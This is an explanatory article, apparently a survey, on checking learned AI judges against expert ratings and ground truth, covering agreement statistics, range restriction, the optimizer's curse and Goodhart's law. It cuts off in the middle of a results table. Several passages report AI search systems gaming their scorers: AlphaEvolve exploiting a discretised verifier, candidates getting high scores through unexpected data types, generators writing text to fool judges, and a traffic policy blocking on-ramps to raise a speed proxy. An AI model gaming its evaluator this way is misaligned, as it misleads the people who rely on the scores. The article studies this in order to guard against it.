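# Validating learned judges against expert rankings and ground truth

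## What a learned judge does and how its agreement is measured

A learned judge is a trained model that scores a piece of work or picks the better of two. Most current ones are large language models given written instructions about what to reward. Developers use them to grade chatbot answers and to steer AI systems that search for new scientific hypotheses, proofs or designs. These searches produce far more candidates than people could read, so the judge's scores determine which few are kept. Validating a judge means comparing its verdicts with something more trustworthy: human experts' ratings or rankings, known answers, or experimental results.

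### A search that runs and measures its candidates

The simplest searches need no learned judge. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that looks for short computer programs that solve a mathematical problem. One of its problems is to find the largest possible cap set. A cap set is a collection of lists, each with n entries of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position when counting wraps back to 0 at 3. At the time, mathematicians knew the exact maximum size only up to n = 6. Large cap sets are hard to find but easy to check, because a program can test every triple and count the members.

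FunSearch works in a cycle:

1. The user supplies an "evaluate" function, which turns a candidate into a number, and a simple starting program.
2. The system draws two programs from its database, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them into a prompt with the weaker one first.
3. A language model writes a third version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. For cap sets, the program gives every list a priority, and a fixed routine adds lists in that order as long as the collection stays valid. The score is the size of the final collection.
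5. The system discards programs that run too long or return something invalid, stores the others with their scores, and goes back to step 2.

This cycle of generating candidates, scoring them, keeping the best and building on them is a discovery loop. The "evaluate" function is a fixed scorer, meaning that it computes a candidate's value by a rule that never changes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples from the language model. For n = 8, four of their 140 runs found a cap set of 512 members, larger than any known before. When selection is this severe, the outcome depends on the scores the evaluator returns.

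Here the number can be trusted because it is the quantity the mathematicians wanted. Anyone who doubts a cap set of 512 members can rerun the check, and an expert's opinion would add nothing. Fixed scorers still go wrong sometimes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, on 67 mathematical problems and reported what they called a "cheating phenomenon". When a condition such as positivity had to hold everywhere but the verifier tested only a discrete approximation, the search could exploit the difference. AlphaEvolve cannot alter its evaluation function, yet *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, reports candidates that received undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. These faults are bugs in code that a person can read and fix before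 running the search again, so people mostly use fixed scorers without a validation study.

FunSearch suits only a narrow range of problems, though. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say it works best when an efficient evaluator exists and the score shows degrees of improvement. They place generating proofs outside its scope because that task lacks a rich enough score. Most scientific ideas meet these conditions even less well.

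### A search scored by a model

No program can compute whether an approved drug would also slow a certain leukaemia, and laboratories cannot test thousands of such hypotheses. Developers therefore use a language model to evaluate them instead. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system in which one component writes hypotheses, another criticises them, and a third compares them in pairs through simulated debates. The third component gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, a number borrowed from chess that rises with wins. A further component rewrites the top-ranked hypotheses, and the new versions re-enter the tournament. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes another system that picks ideas by an Elo tournament.

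Only step 4 of the loop differs. The score is now a model's prediction of quality, so a loop that keeps the highest scores will also select for whatever the model's biases favour. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, showed one such bias by planting flaws in answers to 40 everyday questions and having crowd workers, experts and two language models compare the answers in pairs. GPT-4's verdicts gave an Elo rating of 1206 to answers of about 100 words with about three minor factual errors, and 1096 to correct answers half as long. The experts' verdicts rated the two kinds almost equally, at 1024 and 1029. GPT-4 did not prefer the errors themselves, since its highest rating, 1482, went to long answers without errors. But a loop using GPT-4 as the judge would have tended to keep a longer, slightly wrong candidate over a short, correct one. Both language models are long out of date, so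 these figures are no guide to current ones.

A learned judge can't be repaired by finding a faulty line of code, so its reliability has to be measured against outside evidence. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) notes that wider search helps only to the extent that the evaluation signal is strong, and that the lack of standard measures leaves the assessment of ideas "vague and subjective". Another survey, *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that evaluator systems tend to be lenient and are weak at judging novelty, which is the main purpose of a discovery loop.

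### What the judge is compared with

The reference label is the verdict used as the standard. Four kinds are common, and none is the same as the idea's true worth.

An expert rating is a score on a scale, and experts disagree, sometimes wildly. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), sixteen experts used a five-point scale, and the average rank correlation between two of them was 0.158, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A model judge's correlation with the experts' average was 0.715. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because averaging sixteen people's ratings removes most of their individual noise. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the number of raters, gives a correlation of roughly 0.34 between one typical expert and the average of the other fifteen. The judge still comes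 out ahead, but by a smaller margin. Averaging also hides strong minority support, which matters for discovery, because an odd idea that three experts love and thirteen dismiss gets a mediocre label.

Some "human" ratings are partly machine-made. For a competition between automatic judges, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 640 long research reports written by four AI systems (*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task*). Two people scored each report's readability from scratch. For comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following, a language model proposed scores, and people reviewed them and revised them where needed. This saves a great deal of labour, but a judge that matches those scores may do so partly because it resembles the model that proposed them.

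When experts rank items instead of scoring them, it no longer matters whether a rater is strict or generous. But a ranking does not show how good the items are, since the best of four worthless ideas still ranks first. It also does not show how large the gap is between first and second.

Judges can be scored against known answers without relying on taste, because a proof is either valid or has an error, and a prediction either matched the result or missed it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) separates these correctness labels from preference labels and scores judges differently on each. Accuracy on known answers may not transfer to other judgments, because the problems are already solved, the judge may have seen the solutions in training, and a correct result is not necessarily important.

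The last kind is a measured outcome, the result of testing the idea. It comes closest to what the search is meant to find, but it is scarce because somebody has to pay for every experiment and will usually pay only for candidates that already look good. Outcomes are also proxies. Gottweis and colleagues concede that strong results in cell cultures do not guarantee that a drug works in patients. A failed experiment is ambiguous too, because a good idea can fail a poor test.

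### The measures

Write x for the judge's scores and y for the reference labels, with x̄ and ȳ for their averages. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Spearman's ρ is the same formula applied to ranks, so that only the order counts. If no two of the n candidates tie, and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of candidate i, it simplifies to:

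ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Kendall's τ looks at pairs. Of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, let C be the number that judge and reference put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Pairwise accuracy uses the same counts:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D)

Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so either can be calculated from the other. The best judge in Chen and colleagues' competition had a pairwise accuracy of 0.78, a Spearman correlation of 0.71 and a Kendall's τ of 0.56, all for the same set of scores. Guessing gives 0.5 on the first measure and 0 on the other two, so comparing one study's accuracy directly with another's τ is misleading.

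Ties complicate matters, and they are common, because judges like round numbers. Chen and colleagues use a variant, τ-b, in which T counts the pairs tied only by the judge and U those tied only in the reference:

τ-b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + T)(C + D + U) )

One convention for pairwise accuracy is to count a tie as correct only where the reference also has a tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, reported one judge's agreement with the reference under two other conventions. The judge agreed on 67.6% of pairs when tied pairs were excluded. Its score was 55.2% when an unresolved tie counted as half right, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

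Measured agreement also depends on which candidates go into the calculation. Chen and colleagues compute every measure separately for each question and then average the results, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* does the same by default. This measures within-problem agreement, which suits a search that chooses among candidates for one problem. A correlation pooled over many problems can be much higher even if the judge is no better at making that choice.

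Cohen's κ applies to labels such as "accept" and "reject". It corrects the observed rate of agreement, Pₒ, for the rate Pₑ that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Suppose two reviewers each accept one idea in ten. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, mostly on rejections. If they actually agree 88% of the time, κ is only 0.33.

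Correlation and κ can give very different results. A judge that scores every item one point below the expert correlates perfectly with the expert but never assigns the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) therefore advises interpreting the two kinds of measure separately. Its survey of 13 medical studies found correlations between judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, though ten studies used Pearson and three used Spearman.

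Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with people to the agreement between people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested judges of answer accuracy, found an average κ of 0.801 between people and called a judge human-like if its κ fell within one standard deviation of that. The judges that passed had values from 0.781 to 0.816. This comparison is less useful when the people themselves are unreliable. In Wu and Aji's experiment, experts and crowd workers agreed at a κ of 0.08, which almost any judge could equal. GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with each other at 0.51, but with the experts at only 0.09 and 0.14, respectively. Two judges can share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

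Where the reference is simply correct or incorrect, the usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct item outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(x⁺ > x⁻) + ½ P(x⁺ = x⁻)

Here x⁺ is the score of a correct item and x⁻ is the score of an incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With 10 correct and 90 incorrect items, there are 900 pairs of one correct and one incorrect item. If one incorrect item scores above all the correct ones and the other 89 score below them, the judge orders 890 of the pairs correctly. Its AUC is then about 0.99, even though its top-scoring item is incorrect.

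All these measures average over the whole list. Two others, which Landesberg sets out, look at the choice itself. Both suit best-of-n selection, in which a system samples n candidates for one problem and keeps the one with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of problems on which the judge's favourite is also the best by the reference. Recovery measures how much of the possible gain the choice achieves:

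recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best candidate − quality of random pick)

Each quality is an average over problems. Recovery is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Landesberg gives an example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice among them is random, so the expected quality is about 0.74 and recovery is 0. This can happen even if, across many problems, the judge's scores distinguish easy problems from hard ones quite well.

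Elo ratings turn pairwise verdicts into a single number per candidate. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected score of A, which is its chance of winning if one ignores draws, is:

E(A) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400) )

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (result − E(A)), where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. With K = 32, the value Wu and Aji used, if the two ratings are equal, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A 200-point lead corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. Wu and Aji's long, faulty answers rated 110 points higher than their short, correct ones, which means GPT-4 would have preferred the faulty answer about 65% of the time. An Elo rating summarises the judge's own verdicts, so it is not evidence that those verdicts are right. Gottweis and colleagues note that Co-Scientist's ratings are "not based on independent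 ground truth".

A judge is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often candidates are correct, so that about 70% of the candidates it rates at 70% are correct. A judge does not need to be calibrated to pick the best of n candidates, because adding ten points to every score would ruin its calibration without changing which candidate scores highest.

### Six candidates

Suppose experts rank six research ideas A, B, C, D, E, F, from best to worst, and three judges rank the same ideas.

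| Judge's order | Spearman | Kendall | Pairwise accuracy | Picks the best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A C D E F (first two swapped) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 | no |
| A B C D F E (last two swapped) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 | yes |
| A F E D C B (all but the first reversed) | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.33 | yes |

In the top row, two candidates are each one rank out, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. One of the 15 pairs is in the wrong order, so τ = (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. Both values would usually count as excellent agreement, but a search that keeps only the judge's top-ranked candidate would keep the wrong one. The judge in the middle row has the same coefficients and picks the right candidate. The judge in the bottom row ranks the candidates worse than chance overall, but it would work well for this search because it also picks the right one.

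How much is lost by choosing B instead of A depends on the gaps between the experts' scores, which ranks leave out. If the scores for A to F are 9.0, 8.9, 6, 5, 4 and 3, the mistake loses almost nothing, and recovery is 97%. If they are 9, 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3, so that one idea stands out, the same mistake brings recovery down to 4%. Discovery tends to look like the second case, since people build these systems in the hope of finding a rare candidate much better than the others.

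The same ranking error lowers the coefficients less in a longer list. With 100 candidates and the first two swapped, Kendall's τ is 0.9996. Only 45 of the 4,950 pairs in such a list lie within the top ten, so more than 99% of the comparisons τ counts are ones that a search for the best few never has to make. Recomputing the correlation among the top ten does not fully solve the problem, because correlations decrease for purely statistical reasons when scores span a narrow range, an effect known as range restriction.

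Almost every published validation of a learned judge reports agreement over a broad set of candidates, most of them ordinary. A discovery loop, however, relies on the judge to assess candidates that were selected because it scored them highly. Theory and experiment have to determine whether the agreement found across the broad set still holds for these few.

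## Why overall agreement does not settle agreement at the top

The easiest case to work out is a judge with no particular weakness at any level of quality. Suppose that, across all the candidates a system generates for one problem, the judge's scores and the candidates' true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, each candidate's quality is ρ times its score plus an error that is independent of the score and has variance 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.7, a candidate with a score of 2 has an expected quality of 1.4, and its actual quality lies within 0.7 of that about two-thirds of the time. The same relation holds for poor, middling and excellent candidates, yet agreement looks much worse among the excellent ones.

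### Correlation among the top scorers

Let s be the standard deviation of the scores among the selected candidates, as a fraction of the standard deviation among all of them. Quality among the selected candidates then has a variance of ρ²s² from the scores and 1 − ρ² from the error, which gives the range restriction formula:

r(top) = ρs / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²s²)

If the search keeps the top share p of candidates, those with scores above a cut-off c, the normal curve determines s. Writing φ(c) for the height of the curve at c:

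s² = 1 − λ(λ − c), where λ = φ(c)/p

Here λ is also the average score of the selected candidates. For the top 10%, c is 1.28, λ is 1.755 and s is 0.41. A judge with an overall correlation of 0.7 therefore has a correlation of 0.7 × 0.41 / √(0.51 + 0.49 × 0.17), or about 0.37, among the candidates it scores in the top 10%.

| Correlation over all candidates | Within the judge's top 10% | Within its top 1% |
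|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The correlation falls at the top because the scores bunch together while the errors stay just as large. With ρ = 0.7, the spread of scores in the top 1% is 69% smaller than in the whole set, but the spread of true quality is only 25% smaller. The same judge orders about 75% of all pairs correctly, but roughly 60% of the pairs within its top 10%.

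Psychologists have long used this formula in the opposite direction. A university sees only how the students it admits perform, so it has to estimate an entrance test's correlation with success among all applicants from the correlation among admitted students. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, which goes back to Robert Thorndike. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, recall that Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it ranks the people who passed.

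The same mistake is just as easy to make with learned judges. If a judge's overall correlation is 0.7, a correlation of 0.37 among the top tenth does not suggest that it has failed there, but a correlation of 0.1 would be a warning. Thorndike's formula assumes that quality rises linearly with the score and that the errors are equally large at every score. A validation on ordinary candidates can test both assumptions in the middle of the range, where most of its data lie, but can barely test them at the top.

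Selecting on a combined score also changes the correlations among those selected. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants whose test results and school grades were unrelated, and admitted the 20% with the highest sum. Among those admitted, test results and grades had a correlation of −0.71, because anyone with a weak result on one needed a strong result on the other. The test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants but 0.37 among those admitted. A judge that adds a novelty score to a feasibility score would produce the same pattern, and each score would look less informative among the winners than it really is.

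### What the best of many candidates is worth

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.7, its top-scoring candidate has an expected quality of 0.7 × 2.51, or about 1.76. A random pick would have an expected quality of 0, and a perfect judge's pick 2.51. Recovery is therefore 1.76/2.51, or 0.7, and under joint normality it equals the correlation for any number of candidates. The judge's pick is worse than an average candidate only about once in a hundred searches. Selection helps a great deal even though the judge can barely rank candidates within its own top 1%, because most of the gain comes from discarding the other 99%.

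*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives this result for AI agents that choose between machine-learning experiments. The gain is the product of the selection intensity (the 2.51), the judge's accuracy (the correlation) and the spread of quality among the candidates. Animal breeders call this formula the breeder's equation. Extra candidates make up for a weak judge only slowly, because the expected maximum grows little as candidates are added. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 needs roughly 2,600 candidates to match a judge with 0.7 choosing from 100. According to the paper, assuming normal distributions may overstate the gain from large searches, because these distributions have no upper limit, and generating more candidates also costs money.

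The winner's score is a different matter from its quality. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every single estimate is unbiased. The proof is short, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, sets it out. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and vᵢ an unbiased estimate of it. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Then vₖ ≥ vₘ and μₖ ≤ μₘ, so that:

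μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₘ − vₘ

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for m is unbiased. The left-hand side, the surprise after the choice, therefore averages zero or less, and it averages zero only if the choice is never wrong.

With three equally good options and normal errors of standard deviation 1, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The curse weakens as the options' true values move apart. When they are one standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate is 0.54 too high and the choice is right 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.07 and the choice is nearly always right. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction to the article (2007), which fixed a simulation error that had made the curse look much milder (0.22 instead of 0.54 at one standard deviation apart).

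For a judge, suppose that each score equals the true quality plus an independent, unbiased error. A correlation of 0.7 then implies errors with a standard deviation of 1.02. The best of 100 has an average score of 3.58 and an average quality of 1.76, so the score overstates the quality by 1.83 (the last digits differ by rounding). *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for candidates that share no common error:

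overstatement = (1 − ρ²) × (standard deviation of the scores) × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing treatments in randomised experiments, distinguishes the overstatement of the winner's value from regret, which is the loss from not choosing the best option. In the example, regret is 2.51 − 1.76, or 0.75. The Bayesian correction here multiplies every score by 0.49, which eliminates the overstatement but leaves the order of the candidates, and therefore the regret, unchanged. If the judge's scores are noisier for some candidates than for others, the correction shrinks the noisier scores more, so a candidate with a slightly lower but less noisy score can move into first place.

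Overstatement does damage in a loop that compares a score with a threshold. If a proposed change makes a system worse by an amount e, and the measurement has normal errors with standard deviation e, the measurement will show an improvement 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that the error in those cases averages 1.53e, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half its true harm. A loop that accepts every apparent gain will build its next candidates on that harmful change.

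### Errors with heavy tails

All these numbers depend on the normal curve. If 100 candidates are equally good and the errors are normal, the winner's score is on average 2.51 error standard deviations too high. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) cites a 1954 bound for independent errors drawn from the same distribution, whatever its shape. With M candidates, the average excess can reach (M − 1)/√(2M − 1) standard deviations, which is 7.0 for M = 100. The shape matters so much because the winner comes from the far end of the distribution, whereas a correlation mostly reflects the middle.

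Two judges can therefore have the same correlation with quality and behave very differently at the top. Suppose each judge's score is quality plus an independent error, where quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.73. Both judges then correlate with quality at 0.5. One judge's errors are normally distributed, while the other's follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces mostly modest errors and occasionally a very large one.

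| Judge's score | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, t-distributed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |

If a judge's errors are normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the score. If they are t-distributed, expected quality peaks at a score a little above 3 and then falls back towards the average. Scores of 10 or more are also far more common with t-distributed errors, occurring about once in 900 candidates rather than once in 3.5 million. A search through 1,000 candidates would usually find one and keep it over candidates with scores of 3, which are better on average.

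Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. They write the score as V + X, where V is true quality and X the judge's error, and ask how good the candidates above a threshold t are as t rises. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If V and X are independent, and the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) while the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter:

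E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

When errors are heavy-tailed, the average quality of the candidates with the very highest scores approaches that of candidates picked at random. A very high score is then much more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality, so the score is almost no guide to quality. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates grows without bound, because the most likely way to reach a very high score involves high quality.

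The name refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and proves that which one occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. The t-distributed errors above show both kinds of damage on a small scale. Past the peak, a higher score means lower quality. But the candidates above a threshold are never worse on average than random ones, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of passing when errors are independent of quality. Selection can do worse than chance only if the judge's errors are related to quality, for example because the judge rewards something that makes candidates bad.

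Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are trained to score chatbot answers. The scores were roughly normally distributed for Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts from a chatbot and for a smaller model on random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. These results are only mildly reassuring for a discovery loop, because light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and 16,000 samples reveal little about one-in-a-million cases. Both models are also small and long out of date. The favourable theorem needs errors that are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this condition seems to fail in practice.

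Developers can cap the scores, a safeguard that Kwa and colleagues mention. A cap limits the size of a judge's errors, but a judge that marks out of ten can still give ten to a flawed candidate and nine to an excellent one, so the flawed candidate is chosen. Developers can also average several judges. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), averaging suppresses errors that the judges make separately but leaves errors that they all share. Low correlation between the judges' errors on typical candidates does not guarantee protection at the extremes, and the paper stresses that "covariance alone is not a tail guarantee".

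### The forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, summarised in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents. Validating a judge on ordinary candidates can predict the damage from some of these mechanisms much better than from others.

The regressional form requires only an imperfect correlation. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get players whose skill is, on average, less exceptional than their height. The optimizer's curse and the fall from 2.51 to 1.76 are both examples. *Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest form to beat, by Bayesian correction. That is fair if one knows the distribution of the errors. With the t-distributed errors above, the right correction would rank a score of 3 above a score of 10, but one would need data on very high scores to know to apply it.

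In the extremal form, optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone observed the correlation. *Embedded Agency* compares this form to extrapolation and the regressional form to interpolation. In ordinary research proposals, precise numbers and named mechanisms may well go with careful thought, so a judge that rewards them will agree with experts. A search that keeps raising the score may arrive at proposals crammed with both, unlike any that experts rated. The correlation on ordinary proposals was real, but it gives no evidence about the quality of these new ones. This form is also harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change abruptly beyond the familiar range.

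The causal form arises when the judge and the experts agree for a reason that no longer holds once answers are selected by the judge's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are longer because they are more informative. A reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. A judge that favors long answers, as GPT-4 does, would be vulnerable to this.

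In the adversarial form, the system that produces the candidates works against the judge, for instance by writing text designed to score highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its results are unlikely to capture this form, because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and advises against extrapolating them to stronger models. Agreement on ordinary candidates offers little protection, because a validation set assembled from honest attempts contains no examples of manipulation. A judge can achieve a very high correlation on that set and still fail completely against a system that has found a weakness.

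### How repeated search changes the candidates

Best-of-n selection does not change the generator, so the selected candidate, though unusual, comes from the same source as the candidates used to validate the judge. A discovery loop also builds new candidates from earlier winners, as FunSearch does when it puts high-scoring programs into its prompt. After a few rounds, even the typical candidate may resemble nothing in the validation set.

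*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this shift into a definition. A policy is a rule for how a system acts, and a base policy is the ordinary behaviour that the designer had in mind. A proxy reward is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is *hackable* if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. The definition fits learned judges well. The base policy is the generator before any selection, and r is the correlation that a validation study measures. The definition does not constrain the judge on candidates that the generator never produced.

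Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars regulate the flow among human drivers. With ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But a policy trained to maximise speed blocked the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never behave like this, so data on their driving could not have exposed the fault. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a pandemic and of insulin treatment, in the training of a chatbot and in a small grid world. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestrained optimisation of the proxy made the true reward worse than at the start. Other experiments have traced this overoptimisation step by step as selection pressure increases.

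They also proved how much gain a correlation guarantees. Counting gains in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the base policy. For best-of-n selection without ties, it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With r = 0.7 and normally distributed scores, the guaranteed gain is positive for 2 to 11 candidates, never exceeds 0.31, and is negative from 12 candidates onwards. For 100 candidates the bound is −3.6, whereas the expected gain under joint normality is 1.76. Most real judges will do much better than the worst case, but the difference between those two numbers depends entirely on assumptions about the shape of the errors, which a correlation coefficient does not test. Raising r to 0.9 extends the guarantee to a little over 50 candidates, which is still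 a small search for a discovery loop. The theorem also requires that the base policy could have produced everything the optimised one produces, so it guarantees nothing about candidates the base policy would never have written.

### When agreement does carry over

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by starting from pairwise accuracy. Let ε be the share of pairs of ordinary candidates that the judge gets wrong. A candidate can win only if it is among the n samples, so no kind of candidate can be more than n times as common among winners as among ordinary samples. The judge's error rate when comparing a winner with an ordinary candidate is therefore at most n × ε. If n is much smaller than 1/ε, agreement on ordinary pairs carries over to these comparisons. The paper also proves that, with a well-chosen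 n, best-of-n selection comes within a logarithmic factor of the best worst-case guarantee possible for any method that samples and scores candidates.

But a judge that gets 75% of pairs right has an ε of 0.25, so the guarantee is already empty at four candidates. Even a very accurate judge can reach this limit. Suppose a judge scores 99 candidates in 100 exactly right. The remaining one is of ordinary quality on average, but the judge gives it a score of 5, far above the rest. This judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.89 and order 99% of pairs correctly. The table compares the expected quality of its pick with that of the pick made by the judge with normal errors and a correlation of 0.7.

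| Candidates | Normal errors, 75% of pairs correct | One in 100 overrated, 99% of pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 0.00 |

With 10 candidates, the more accurate judge is better, as its validation figures would suggest. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate is overrated, in which case an overrated candidate wins. With 1,000, there is practically always an overrated candidate, and the search does no better than picking at random.

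As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top 1/M of candidates instead of taking the highest-scoring one. The error is then at most about M × ε, however many candidates the system generates. In the example, a random choice from the top tenth of a large pool has an expected quality of 1.62, because nine in ten of those candidates are excellent. With the normal-error judge, the same method gives a lower expected quality than taking the top pick of 1,000 (1.23 instead of 2.27). Developers can tell which judge they have only by looking at high-scoring candidates.

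Overall agreement is a fair guide to the top when several conditions hold together:

- The validation used candidates from the generator that the search will use, and measured within-problem agreement.
- Quality goes on rising with the score up to the highest scores, and the errors do not grow there.
- Extreme errors are rarer than extreme quality, and the errors do not depend on features that the search can increase at will. This also presupposes that the generator sometimes produces excellent candidates.
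- The number of candidates is small in relation to the judge's error rate, or the system limits how hard it selects.

A single round of best-of-n selection can satisfy all of these conditions. A loop that rewrites its winners may satisfy them in the first round but not in the next, because selection changes what the generator produces. Validating the judge then requires measuring agreement again on candidates from later rounds.

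## Judges compared with expert panels rating research ideas

Five studies from 2026 compare language-model judges of research ideas with human experts. In most, the judges agree with experts only modestly or hardly at all, but in two, the best judge seems to agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. The results differ partly because the researchers chose the ideas and measured agreement in different ways.

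### Scientists rating ideas drawn from their own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran the largest comparison. They invited 112,101 authors of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 took part. For each paper, a language model summarised the scientific puzzle and its background without revealing the authors' hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses. Each author received five, picked to differ as much as possible in meaning, and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. A comprehension test and the removal of careless answers left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 participants.

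Three models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web) scored the same hypotheses with the same instructions. No model's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any criterion. All three mostly gave scores slightly above the middle of the scale. Telling them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

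A correlation of 0.35 is better than it looks, because each hypothesis normally had only one human rater. A single rating partly reflects that person's strictness, mood and taste, which no judge can predict. The ratings of the sixteen experts in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* had an average correlation of 0.158 with one another. If the scientists disagreed as much, a judge that predicted the average expert opinion exactly would correlate with one scientist's ratings at only √0.158, or about 0.40.

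Comparing hypotheses rated by the same scientist removes differences in strictness. Bao and colleagues set aside 5,000 such pairs, all without ties in the human ratings, and measured pairwise accuracy:

| Judge | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading reward models | 50–53% | 51–55% | 47–51% |
| Prompted models, scoring each idea separately | 36–41% | 43–55% | 30–43% |
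| Prompted models, asked which idea is better | 56–59% | 60–61% | 53–61% |
| Model trained on the scientists' ratings, biology | 62% | 67% | 69% |

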